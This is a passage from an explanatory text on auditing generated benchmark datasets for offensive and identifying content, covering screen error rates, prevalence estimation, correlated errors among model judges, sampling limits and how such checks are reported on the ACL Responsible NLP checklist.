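Scores near zero mean that the tools caught almost none of the harmful prompts. A classifier built to detect abusive language has no reason to flag a polite question about fraud, and a group whose standard covers only offensive and identifying content may not want it flagged. But the developers of MARS ran the same Azure filter before declaring their dataset safe, and its result here shows that a clean report can mean little for kinds of text that the filter doesn't handle well.

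### Dialect, identity and over-filtering

Automatic screens often wrongly flag text by or about particular groups more than other text. In the older research that Sabadin and colleagues review, classifiers trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The training labels were partly responsible. Annotators labelled fewer of these tweets offensive when researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in.

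Newer models still have trouble with reclaimed slurs and quotations. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the model GLM flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of the 13 harmless statements it flagged about Black people contained reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for certain groups. Once the study controlled for differences in wording, the gap shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Another model, MiniMax, flagged 27 of 173 statements that quoted hate speech in order to challenge it.

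Naming an identity is sometimes enough for a model to flag a sentence. In Hu's example, two models flagged a sentence about how hard and how freeing it was to come out to one's parents. But OLMo-2-7B passed the statement "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools."

Deleting every flagged item may remove harmless stories about gay families and still leave in a contemptuous remark that contains no slur. As with items flagged by a reader, a person should review the automatically flagged items before the research group removes any. The group should also count the flags by seed, language and the people mentioned. A cluster of false alarms on one subject is a reason to change the threshold or the checker's prompt.

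Published false-alarm rates can be too high if the reference labels are wrong. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that a notable portion of its model's apparent false alarms were reasonable on review. The developers were judging their own model, but such disputes are likely because people often disagree about whether text is offensive.

### Ten violations in 10,000 items

Suppose that ten of the research group's 10,000 items violate the standard and the screen has a specificity of 99%. The screen will wrongly flag about 100 of the 9,990 acceptable items. The table compares two possible sensitivities.

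| | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Violating items caught | 9 | 5 |
| Violating items missed | 1 | 5 |
| Acceptable items flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Total flagged | 109 | 105 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8% | 5% |

The last row follows from a standard formula in epidemiology, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* sets out for medical tests:

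share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

More than nine in ten flags are false alarms, even though the screen is right about 99% of acceptable items, because the remaining 1% far outnumber the violations. The total number of flags also does not indicate the screen's sensitivity, because chance alone moves the number of false alarms up or down by about ten, more than the difference between 109 and 105 flags.

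Accuracy, the share of all items that a screen classifies correctly, is just as uninformative. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) reports 97.7% accuracy for a pipeline that used two OpenAI models to find hateful posts on the social network Bluesky. Of 133 labelled posts, three were hateful. The pipeline caught one of them and wrongly flagged one harmless post. A program that flagged nothing would have had exactly the same accuracy. (The paper also gives the sensitivity, 33%, and its authors relied on manual inspection for the final selection.)

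### Estimating prevalence from the flags

If the group knows its screen's error rates, it can try to work backwards from the flags to the number of violations. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives the usual method. The flagged share consists of violations that the screen caught and acceptable items that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

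Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 109 flags among 10,000 items, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the corrected rate is (0.0109 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or about 0.1%. This is ten items, which matches the true number. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to model judges, using error rates estimated from human-labelled items.

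The method works badly when violations are rarer than false alarms. The numerator is the flagged share minus the false-alarm rate, here 1.09% minus 1%, so a small error in either number can be larger than the difference between them. If the group believes the false-alarm rate is 1% but it is really 2%, the screen will flag about 209 items and the formula will give 122 violations instead of ten. If the true rate is 0.9%, the screen will flag about 99 items and the estimate will be slightly below zero.

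When the formula gives a negative prevalence, which is impossible, users commonly replace it with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this in a study of how often scientific reviewers make similar points. Doing so in a content check is risky because readers could mistake the zero for evidence that the benchmark is clean.

The group can't easily measure the false-alarm rate precisely enough to estimate the number of violations. If it runs the screen on 1,000 acceptable items and gets ten flags, the 95% interval for the rate is roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. With 109 flags in the benchmark, the estimated number of violations could then range from zero to 66. Even if the group knew both error rates exactly, the estimate of ten violations would have a standard error of about 11, because the number of false alarms varies by chance.

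*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a weak screen also makes the estimate unstable, because the denominator gets close to zero. If a screen flags violating and acceptable items at the same rate, its flags contain no information about prevalence, and the formula divides by zero. For HurtLex on the English test statements, the denominator would be negative.

When violations are rare, the uncorrected flagged share is usually much higher than the true prevalence. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that the relative error depends mainly on the false-alarm rate divided by the prevalence. Here that ratio is ten, and the flagged share is about 11 times the true prevalence.

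Having people read the flagged items avoids most of this difficulty. If they read all 109 and confirm nine violations, the false alarms no longer affect the estimate. The group can then divide nine by the screen's sensitivity of 90% to estimate that there are ten violations in total. It still needs a good estimate of sensitivity, and people should also read a sample of the items that the screen passed.

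If a screen flags nothing, the value of that result depends on the screen's sensitivity. With ten violations present, a screen that catches 90% of violations would almost never miss them all, while one that catches 20% would do so about 11% of the time. If there were only two violations, the weaker screen would miss both 64% of the time. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge with a sensitivity of roughly 20%, which checked the conversations of AI agents handling transactions and flagged nothing in one batch. The paper rightly concludes that a near-zero flag rate from such a judge is weak evidence of the true number of faults.

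### When two checkers miss the same items

A second checker helps only if it catches violations that the first one misses. Suppose each misses 10% of violations and people read every item that either one flags. If their errors are independent, 1% of violations get past both, but if they miss the same items, 10% do, and the second checker only adds false alarms.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. For checkers with miss rates m₁ and m₂, it becomes

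share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ × √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With two miss rates of 10%, this is 1% plus 9% times ρ. The team had 15 open models judge true and false claims, and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the errors in their answers. At that correlation, two such checkers would let through about 3.3% of violations, more than three times as many as independent ones.

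Developers often choose a checker from another company to make its errors more independent, but the evidence for this is mixed. Gorbett and colleagues also used simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate checker from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another.

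Knowing which company made each model isn't a reliable way to tell which models make similar mistakes. In one dataset in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection between them, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so this problem may not disappear as models improve.

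Adding many judges helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among the errors of nine model judges. The usual formula for the effective number of independent votes is

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation]

where k is the number of judges. For nine judges it gives 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. At the same correlation, a panel of three, like the one for OR-Bench, would be worth 1.7 votes.

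None of these studies measured offensive content, so the correlations may differ for it. Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge fixed claims, and they note that errors may overlap more when one model judges text that the other wrote.

The generator and the checker are likely to share the most mistakes when the same model does both jobs, as in MAGPIE. Suppose the model applies the term "hate speech" only to slurs and threats. It may then write a joke based on a stereotype despite the prohibition, and pass the joke during checking for the same reason.

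### One model in every role

*VeriMath* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a single model to write, verify and correct mathematics questions for Vietnamese schools, with a different prompt for each role. A question had to pass verification three times in a row, and the model could revise it up to three times. The team ran the whole process separately with Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model produced accepted questions for 47 of 50 requirements (94%).

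Teachers who didn't know where the questions came from then reviewed 44 from the first model and 39 from the second. They considered about 56% of each set ready to use. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier with its own prompt isn't fully independent.

However, the 94% is the share of requirements that eventually led to an accepted question, often after repairs. The teachers judged about 95% of the questions mathematically correct but applied stricter standards of clarity and difficulty. The gap between 94% and 56% therefore doesn't measure shared blind spots. The study didn't try a verifier from another model family, so we can't tell how much one would have helped.

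The repeated checks are also less reassuring than they seem, because a verifier can make the same error each time. If it misses a certain fault 10% of the time and its errors are independent, the fault survives three checks once in 1,000 times. If it always misses the fault, the fault survives however many checks are run.

People can miss the same faults that a model misses. One of the questions that the teachers reviewed asked for the equation of a plane, and two of the four options were the same equation, one with all the signs reversed, so both were correct. The two reviewers rejected the question for its presentation but marked the mathematics as correct.

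If the generator takes part in checking, the rule for combining verdicts matters. In *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) had three models, including the one that wrote the questions, test whether each question was answerable from its source document. They discarded a question if any of the three failed to answer it correctly. The generator's verdict could therefore only remove questions, whereas under a majority vote it could have kept a bad question that another model had rejected.

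### Comparing a model's verdicts with people's

A direct way to evaluate a checker is to have people check the same items and compare the faults they find with the checker's. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* for BenchMaker, a system that writes multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote the questions, and the team deliberately chose a judge from another model family, Qwen-Plus.

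The researchers read 80 random items and found six faulty ones. Three had the wrong answer marked as correct, and three had no correct option. The judge found five faulty items, including three of those six.

| | Judge found a fault | Judge found no fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People found a fault | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| People found no fault | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 5 | 75 | 80 |

The judge's labels matched people's on 75 of the 80 items (94%), but it flagged only three of the six faults that people found. With only six faults to test it on, its true sensitivity could be from about 12% to 88%. The two items that only the judge flagged could be false alarms or faults that people missed, and someone would have to recheck them to find out.

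The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many faults both the people and the judge missed. If all eight flagged items are really faulty and the two lists are independent, the expected total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10, so neither found two of the faults. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If people and the judge tend to miss the same faults, the true number will be higher.

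All of these were validity faults, so the study shows how to compare checkers but gives no rate for offensive or private content. The research group couldn't get such a rate by repeating the exercise on 80 random items either. If 10,000 items included ten violations, a random sample of 80 would contain none about 92% of the time. The group would have to plant violations among the items before giving them to both the model and the readers.

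## Reading a sample and calculating what it shows

After screening its 10,000 items, the research group picks 100 at random, reads them and finds none that violate its standard. It wants to know how many of the other 9,900 could violate it.

### The upper limit for a clean sample

Suppose a share p of all items violates the standard. A randomly chosen item is then acceptable with probability 1 − p, and n such items are all acceptable with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A sample of 100 would be clean less than once in 30,000 tries if p were 10%, but 37% of the time if p were 1%. If the group finds no violations in 100 items, it can therefore dismiss a rate of 10% but not a rate of 1%.

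At 95% confidence, the upper limit is the prevalence at which the chance of a clean sample falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For a sample of 100, the upper limit is 2.95%, or about 295 of the 10,000 items.

A shortcut called the rule of three approximates the limit as 3/n, which is 3% for 100 items and 0.3% for 1,000. It comes from taking logarithms of both sides of the equation, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right side is very close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so p is about 3/n. The shortcut works well for samples of more than about 30. For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces the 3.

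The limit means only that if 295 or more items were bad, a random sample of 100 would be clean at most about 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that fewer than 295 items are bad, because that chance would also depend on what the group knew beforehand, such as how often its generator writes offensive text. With a modern generator the true number is probably much lower, but these 100 items alone don't show that it is, or that the prohibition is the reason.

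Statistical software often reports 3.6% for the same sample because it calculates a two-sided interval by default, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A clean sample can't rule out a prevalence of zero, so there is no lower end to calculate, and the one-sided limit makes more sense.

### How many items to read

The formula treats the benchmark as if it were endless. In a real benchmark, the items that people have read are no longer in doubt, which helps if they have read a large part of it. If D of N items violate the standard, the chance that a random sample of n items misses all of them is

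[(N − n) / N] × [(N − n − 1) / (N − 1)] × …, with D factors in total.

Each factor is the chance that one more violating item is among the unread ones. The table's third column gives the largest D for which their product is still above 5%. ETOM and MARS used the sample sizes of 200 and 500.

| Items read, all clean | Upper limit from the formula | Most violating items that a set of 10,000 could contain | Chance of a clean sample if ten items violate |
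|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 293 | 90% |
| 200 | 1.49% | 147 | 82% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 58 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 28 | 35% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 8 | 3% |
| 9,500 | 0.03% | 0 | almost zero |

The group would need about 3,000 clean items to rule out a prevalence above 0.1% according to the formula, or about 2,400 after allowing for the size of the set. Reading 2,400 items at 30 seconds each would take 20 hours.

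Ruling out even one bad item is much harder. The probability that a random sample misses a single bad item equals the unread share of the set, so the group would have to read 9,500 of the 10,000 items to bring that probability down to 5%, and reading the rest would take little more work.

If people read a random half of the items and find no violations, they can be 95% confident that the whole set contains at most four violating items, regardless of its size, because five would all fall in the unread half only about 3% of the time.

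For smaller samples, the number of items matters far more than their share of the benchmark. A developer who reads 10% of a 500-item benchmark has read 50 items, and 27 of the 500 (5.4%) could still be bad. Reading 10% of a 100,000-item benchmark means reading 10,000 items, which lowers the limit on the share of bad items to about 0.03%.

### Allowing for what readers miss

So far, the calculation has assumed that readers notice every violation in front of them. If they catch only 70%, a prevalence of p leads them to flag 0.7 × p of the items they read. The clean sample limits that flagged share to 2.95%, so the limit on the prevalence itself is

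2.95% / 0.70 = 4.2%

or about 420 items.

The 70% sensitivity is an estimate from planted items. If readers found 28 of 40, their true sensitivity could be as low as about 56%, which would raise the limit to 5.3%.

The limit can also differ greatly between kinds of content. The reader described earlier found only two of ten planted items that offend in one culture, which gives an estimated sensitivity of 20% for that kind of content. For such content, the same clean sample of 100 gives a limit of nearly 15%.

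Two readers who each catch 70% and make independent mistakes will together catch 91%, which lowers the limit to 3.2%. As with two automatic checkers, the gain is smaller if the readers tend to miss the same items.

### Spot checks and items from the same seed

The formula works only if every item had the same chance of being in the sample. Someone who picks items while scrolling through the file doesn't give them equal chances, because they may favour short items, items near the top, or topics they know. Searching likely places is a good way to find violations, but if the search finds none, no formula can turn that result into a percentage. A script should therefore choose the sample at random from a list of all the items, and the group should keep the script so others can repeat the selection.

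The first 100 items in the group's file come from the first two seeds, 50 from each. If each seed's 50 items are either all faulty or all sound, reading those 100 items in effect checks only two seeds. Even if the two seeds had been chosen at random, the limit would be 1 − 0.05^(1/2), or 78%.

Real faults will usually be somewhere between this extreme and complete independence. Survey statisticians allow for such clustering with an effective sample size:

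effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of items read per seed, and ρ is the correlation between items from the same seed. With 50 items per seed and a ρ of only 0.1, the 100 items give about as much information as 17 independent ones, and the limit is roughly 16%. The group can't estimate ρ from a clean sample, because it contains no violations to compare.

It is easier to avoid the problem by reading one random item from each of the 200 seeds, which takes about an hour and 40 minutes. If a bad seed spoils all its items, the sample will include one of them. If the faults are scattered, the limit is no higher than the 1.49% for an ordinary random sample of 200.

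Near-duplicates cause the same difficulty even when they come from different seeds. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) discuss this in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* for a related audit, which tests whether a model saw a benchmark's items during training. They treat repeated outputs for one item as a single observation and count groups of near-duplicates instead of individual items.

Their study also found that a standard approximation for the number of items an audit needs failed in all nine of the settings that passed the study's validity checks. A method that simulated the actual test corrected this and erred on the side of caution. Our research group can run a similar simulation before anyone starts reading. We mark some items in a copy of the file as bad, in whatever pattern we are worried about, and have a script draw thousands of samples according to the plan. The share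 of samples with no marked item estimates the chance that the real check would miss such a pattern.

### When the sample contains violations

Suppose instead that the group finds two violating items among its 100. The best estimate is then that 2% of the 9,900 unread items, or 198, also violate the standard, so deleting the two would not justify describing the rest of the benchmark as clean.

An exact 95% interval shows how uncertain that estimate is. Its lower end is the prevalence at which a sample of 100 would contain two or more violations only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the prevalence at which such a sample would contain two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For two violations in 100, the interval runs from 0.24% to 7.0%, or from 24 to about 700 items in the benchmark, and deleting the two that the readers found barely changes that range.

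The group also cannot keep taking new samples until one is clean and report only that one, because a clean sample may turn up by chance. At a prevalence of 2%, a sample of 100 is clean 13% of the time, and at least one of ten such samples is clean about 76% of the time.

The two bad items are more useful as clues. If one is an insult from a seed about football fans, someone should read every item from that seed and from similar seeds. If the other contains a real-looking phone number, the pattern search needs fixing. After these corrections, the group can take one new random sample of a size it chose in advance and calculate a limit from that.

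In *XDomainBench*, Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026) also used the faults found in one half of their data to screen the other half for similar problems. Their benchmark contains 8,598 conversations, with 52,582 questions in total, about science and other subjects. Many of the conversations combine several fields. Six PhD students inspected one half of the content, checking whether each sample was coherent and realistic, whether its answers were valid, and whether its difficulty and mix of subjects changed as intended. They found problems in 0.4%.

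The students read half of the benchmark, a serious effort for one this large. If the 0.4% refers to whole conversations, they found about 17 faulty ones. If the team had chosen that half at random, the unread half would have contained between 7 and 31 faulty conversations before the screening (a 95% interval). But the paper doesn't explain how the team chose which half to read, so the range is only a guide.

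The screening could remove faults like those the students had seen, but it might miss other kinds. If one kind made up a tenth of all faults, a set of 17 examples would include none of that kind about one time in six.

The 0.4% concerns validity. The students' checklist covered criteria such as format and whether a question had one clear answer, but not offence. The team removed unsafe content and explicit personal data separately, and never used the same seed to generate a replacement. This rule is sensible if certain seeds tend to produce faults, but the paper doesn't report how much unsafe content or personal data remained.

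### Items added after the check

An upper limit applies only to the set the sample came from. If the research group generates 2,000 more items a week later, the seeds will be new and the company may have updated the model, so the earlier limit doesn't cover the new items. It also doesn't cover translations, rewritten items or replacements for deleted ones. The group should finish the file before taking the sample, and separately sample any items it has to add later.

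*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) shows what can happen when someone applies a limit from one dataset to another. The paper covers two collections of captioned web images that developers use to train image models. LAION-400M has about 400 million images, and LAION-2B-en, a later collection from the same source, has more than two billion. The team took 100,000 captions from each of the collections' 160 files, for a total of 3.2 million from the smaller collection and 12.8 million from the larger. A classifier scored each sampled caption for hateful, targeted or aggressive language. People didn't read them all, so the results are counts of flagged captions, not confirmed violations.

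The classifier flagged 0.298% of captions in the smaller collection, with a 95% interval of 0.292% to 0.304%. Someone who applied the top of that interval to the larger collection would predict at most 7.1 million flagged captions there. But the larger collection's own sample had a rate of 0.344%, with an interval starting at 0.341%, which implies at least 7.9 million. (The paper puts the top of the range at 8.6 million. Its own upper rate of 0.347% implies about 8.05 million, given the 2.32 billion captions reported in an earlier paper on the audit, *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (2023).)

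Birhane and colleagues suggest that the extrapolation failed partly because captions from connected parts of the web aren't independent. However, the share of hateful captions in the larger collection's 128 files ranged from 0.297% to 0.382%, about as much variation as chance would produce in samples of 100,000, so there is little sign that hateful captions clustered in particular files. The simpler explanation is that the two collections had different contents. Birhane and colleagues also suggest that the later one may have drawn on worse parts of the web, and they note that its makers had relaxed a filter for how well captions matched images. Even a sample of millions from one collection can't reflect changes like these in the other.

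In this case the flagged rate rose by only about 15%. The two collections came from the same source through similar methods, and the rate could change much more in a benchmark that switches to new seeds or a new generator.

### Reading the risky items in full

A random sample contains mostly harmless items. If a group can tell where violations are likely, it can divide the benchmark into parts and read a larger share of the items in the risky parts. Statisticians call this stratified sampling.

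Suppose 500 of the 10,000 items come from seeds about bullying or angry neighbours, or put a person's name next to other personal details. The group reads all 500 and removes the violations. It then reads a random 300 of the other 9,500 and finds no violations. The 95% upper limit on the violation rate in those 9,500 is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%, which is about 94 items. If the readers caught every violation in the first 500, 94 is also the limit for the whole benchmark.

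A plain random sample of 800 would take the same amount of reading and, if it contained no violations, would give a lower upper limit of about 37 items. But it would usually remove fewer violations. If 40 items violate the standard and 36 of them are in the risky part, a random sample of 800 will find about three, while reading the risky part can find and remove all 36. A group that mainly wants to protect the people who use its benchmark should usually start with the risky part, and add a larger random sample if it also needs a low limit.

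Reading every risky item doesn't guarantee finding every violation. If readers catch 70% of violations, they would miss about 11 of the 36, and the limit for the other 9,500 items would rise from 94 to about 135. If a second reader can do only part of the work, it is best to have them read the risky items.

A group that reads only some of the risky items has to weight its results. Suppose it reads 250 of the 500 and finds five violations, then reads 300 of the others and finds none. Dividing five by 550 gives 0.9%, which would mean about 91 violations in the benchmark. That is far too high, because risky items make up 45% of the sample but only 5% of the benchmark. The correct estimate multiplies the rate in each part by the size of that part:

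(5/250) × 500 + (0/300) × 9,500 = 10 violations

The true number could still be much higher, since up to 94 violations could remain in the second part.

### Sampling what a screen has passed

An automatic screen divides the benchmark into items it flagged and items it passed. People can read all the flagged items and a random sample of the passed ones. They need the sample to estimate what the screen missed.

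In the earlier example, the screen flagged 109 items and caught nine of the ten violations, which left one among the 9,891 items it passed. A random sample of 300 of those items would include the last violation only 3% of the time. If the sample is clean, the upper limit is about 98 violations among the passed items. That result is consistent with a screen that caught nine of ten violations or one that caught nine of 107. A clean sample therefore limits how many violations could remain in the benchmark but gives hardly any information about how well the screen works.

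Social media companies have a similar problem on a larger scale. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that this should include recall, also called sensitivity. To calculate recall, a company has to estimate how many violating posts its system missed, and with plain random sampling it may have to pay people to read a very large number of posts. Wei and colleagues propose stratified sampling using a trained classifier. In their simulations, this made the estimate much cheaper.

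A benchmark group can do this by sorting the passed items by classifier score, reading a large share of those just below the threshold and a smaller share of the rest, and weighting the results as before. It shouldn't skip low-scoring items, because a classifier that misses an implicit insult may give it a very low score.

The sample should also include every field of an item, as the LAION audit shows. LAION came with a score for unsafe images, calculated from the image alone. When Birhane and colleagues applied the recommended threshold to the larger collection, the text classifier still rated 0.24% of the remaining captions as probably hateful. Some inoffensive pictures had captions about sexual violence against women. Similarly, a screen that checks only a benchmark's prompts could pass an offensive reference answer.

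In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion web images with captions. Its makers had run a face detector on the images so that the download software could blur people's faces. To look for faces it had missed, the team ran a second detector, from Amazon, on a random sample of 100,000 images. The second detector detected faces in 1,445 images where the first had detected none. The team looked at all 1,445 and confirmed that 854 showed human faces. Most of the others were drawings, and the rest were false alarms.

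At that rate, the blurring would miss human faces in about 109 million images across the whole collection, with an interval of 100 to 119 million. This is a lower bound, since the team didn't count faces that both detectors missed. Most of the missed faces were very small, though, so it would often be hard to recognise anyone from them.

The same audit estimated how many of the images show real people's résumés. The team took a random sample of 12.8 million images, or one in a thousand, and used software to extract their text. Searching that text for words such as "resume" and "cover letter" produced 3,770 candidates. The team could still download 3,634 of these, and 805 were legible résumés or cover letters that weren't obviously fake. For 168 of the 805, the team found a public profile or news article that matched the document in at least three details, such as job title and university.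 Multiplying by 1,000 gives an estimate of 168,000 such documents in the whole collection, with an interval of 136,000 to 200,000.

Hong and colleagues rightly treat this as a lower bound too. A keyword search misses résumés that don't contain the chosen words, and many people have no public profile to match. About a fifth of the image links in the sample no longer worked. The interval doesn't account for any of this because it covers only random sampling error.

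The audit also found passports, driving licences and credit cards with their security codes. The team didn't need to estimate how many there were in total, because even one can raise a legal problem.

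## Reporting the check and judging someone else's report

People who download the research group's benchmark did not see anyone screen the 10,000 items or read the sample of 100, so they have only the group's own account, which in most papers is a sentence or two. The statement "We found no offensive content" would be true whether two people had read every item or one person had scrolled through the first 20.

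### What the ACL checklist asks

In natural language processing (NLP), authors often write such a sentence because a form requires it. Conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) share a peer-review system called ACL Rolling Review, and authors who submit a paper have to fill in its *Responsible NLP Research checklist*. In question B4, they state whether they discussed how they checked their data for offensive content and for information that "names or uniquely identifies individual people", and how they protected or anonymised it. They can answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and must cite a section of the paper for a "yes" or give a reason for a "no".

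The guidance suggests checking "with a script, manually on a sample, etc." It doesn't specify a sample size or how to choose the sample, and it doesn't require authors to estimate how many violations the script or the reader might miss. A truthful "yes" could therefore mean that someone read ten items or 10,000.

The form's requirements are stricter for experimental results, where the guidance recommends error bars or Clopper–Pearson confidence intervals. A Clopper–Pearson interval is the exact interval for a proportion, and its one-sided version for a clean sample is the upper limit that the research group has already calculated. Authors who follow this advice for their accuracy scores can therefore use the same method for B4.

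The guidance also allows for offensive content that belongs in the data, such as swear words in ordinary text or examples in a study of hate speech. *SentGuard* (2026) uses this allowance sensibly. Its dataset tests filters that check a model's answer sentence by sentence, so the developers state that it may contain harmful text. They still screened it for names, email addresses, phone numbers and passwords, and removed or masked those that weren't needed for the safety label. The statement would be stronger if it gave the number of identifiers they masked and the number a second search found afterward.

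ACL Rolling Review calls a "no" answer "perfectly acceptable" with a proper justification, and reviewers are instructed not to penalise honesty about limitations. A "yes" means only that the paper discusses a check, not that the data are clean.

### The published checklists of 2025

For years, only the people involved in reviewing a paper saw its checklist. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) then announced that completed checklists would appear alongside accepted papers, starting with that year's EMNLP conference.

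In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected the checklist forms for 3,214 papers, 1,809 from the main track and 1,405 from Findings, a companion track. Each form has 23 questions, which gave them 73,922 responses.

The forms were PDFs, and extracting the answers was harder than the researchers expected. Their first attempt was only about 75% accurate because the software misread tick boxes and lost parts of the explanations. In the final version, a program converted each form to text and an image, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini read the ticks from the image and the explanations from the text.

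The researchers then compared a stratified sample of 71 papers, containing 2,911 items, with the original PDFs and found three errors. Many papers could copy this way of reporting a check. It gives the sample size, what the researchers compared and how many errors they found, so readers can calculate that the true error rate is probably between 0.02% and 0.3%.

In the main track, B4 had the fewest "yes" answers of the six questions about data, code and models. Jinnath and Zhao also report that it had the highest rate of "not applicable". They suggest that either the data didn't need anonymising or nobody had checked.

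"Not applicable" can be the right answer. A paper that proves a theorem has no data to check, and an experiment in which a model chooses between a few fixed words has little. But B4 covers data that authors used as well as data they collected, so a team that tests a model on public forum posts can't skip the question because someone else gathered the posts. The answers alone don't show how many authors had little or nothing to check and how many had used data that others collected.

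The study also examined 2,074 "no" answers from the main track. Jinnath and Zhao classed 44.9% of the explanations as inadequate: 721 had ten words or fewer, and 213 were blank. These figures cover all the questions, so they don't show how well authors explained a "no" to B4.

Word count is a crude measure, as Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge. One of their example explanations, "The artifacts are used with their original license", has eight words and would fail. For B4, "All items are arithmetic expressions without names or words" would be a complete answer in nine words. The blank boxes are better evidence of a problem, and they make up about 10% of the "no" answers.

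Contradictory answers also suggest that some authors filled in the form carelessly. In 171 main-track papers (9.5%), the authors said they had neither used nor created any data, code or models, and then answered "yes" to a question about them. Some may have misunderstood the first question.

The "yes" answers matter more for judging content checks, and the study doesn't settle whether the sections authors cited answer the question. On a separate question about the risks of the work, some authors cited a limitations section that discussed only technical details. Authors may also feel some pressure to answer "yes". Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier analysis of 10,405 submissions in which papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates, though this may be because careful authors write better papers.

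### Statements that describe a check

Judging a "yes" requires reading the statement behind it. The examples here from 2025 and 2026 are short disclosures, mostly in appendices and often about low-risk data. A missing number in one of them does not suggest that the data contain anything offensive.

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) examines how language models represent sentences internally. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the study's 750 starting sentences and 50 variations on each, for a total of 38,250 sentences. Its prompts prohibited offensive, sexual and political content, brands and personal information. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the same company, then checked the sentences against the same restrictions.

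This supports the claim that a second model looked for such content, and Wu and Khosla don't claim much more. They acknowledge that a small amount of offensive or personal content may remain. They also publish unusually detailed rejection counts, which show how many of the at least 29,780 discarded sentences a program rejected and how many the auditor rejected.

The most useful missing number is how many sentences the auditor rejected for their content rather than for bad grammar or repeated wording. If it rejected 40 as offensive, readers would know that the generator had broken the prohibition and that the auditor could catch at least some violations. If it rejected none, they would need to know how well it catches violations planted as a test. Wu and Khosla also read ten random examples of each of the five types of variation, but they did so to check whether the examples met the definition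 of their type. They ran a safety classifier on text from public datasets and don't mention running it on the generated sentences, which would have been easy to do.

A keyword search with spot checks supports a narrower claim. In *Memory-Driven Role-Playing*, Wang, You and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from dialogues in 16 English and Chinese novels to test whether models stay in character. They searched for keywords and for patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers, did "manual spot checks" and excluded any overt slurs and explicit harassment they found.

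Readers can reasonably conclude that the benchmark contains few of the words on their list, but the paper gives neither the list nor the number of dialogues that people read. The number removed would also be informative, because one source is *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, which contains racial slurs. The starting pool had only 572 dialogues, so one person could have read them all in under ten hours at a minute each. Wang and colleagues explain that they replaced characters' names to stop models from recognising famous books, which makes clear that the replacement was not a privacy check.

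A random sample of a stated size is easier for an outsider to use. Dong and colleagues reported finding nothing offensive in 200 random items from ETOM. If the sample came from the benchmark's 2,075 tasks and the readers missed nothing, up to 29 of the tasks could be offensive at 95% confidence. The paper doesn't include this calculation, but anyone can do it from the two published numbers, and measuring the readers' sensitivity would make it more precise.

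Reading every item removes sampling error and leaves only what the readers miss. In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 write harder versions of Korean exam questions. They ran a pattern search on all 287 questions in the final set, at least one annotator read each question in full, and nobody raised any concerns.

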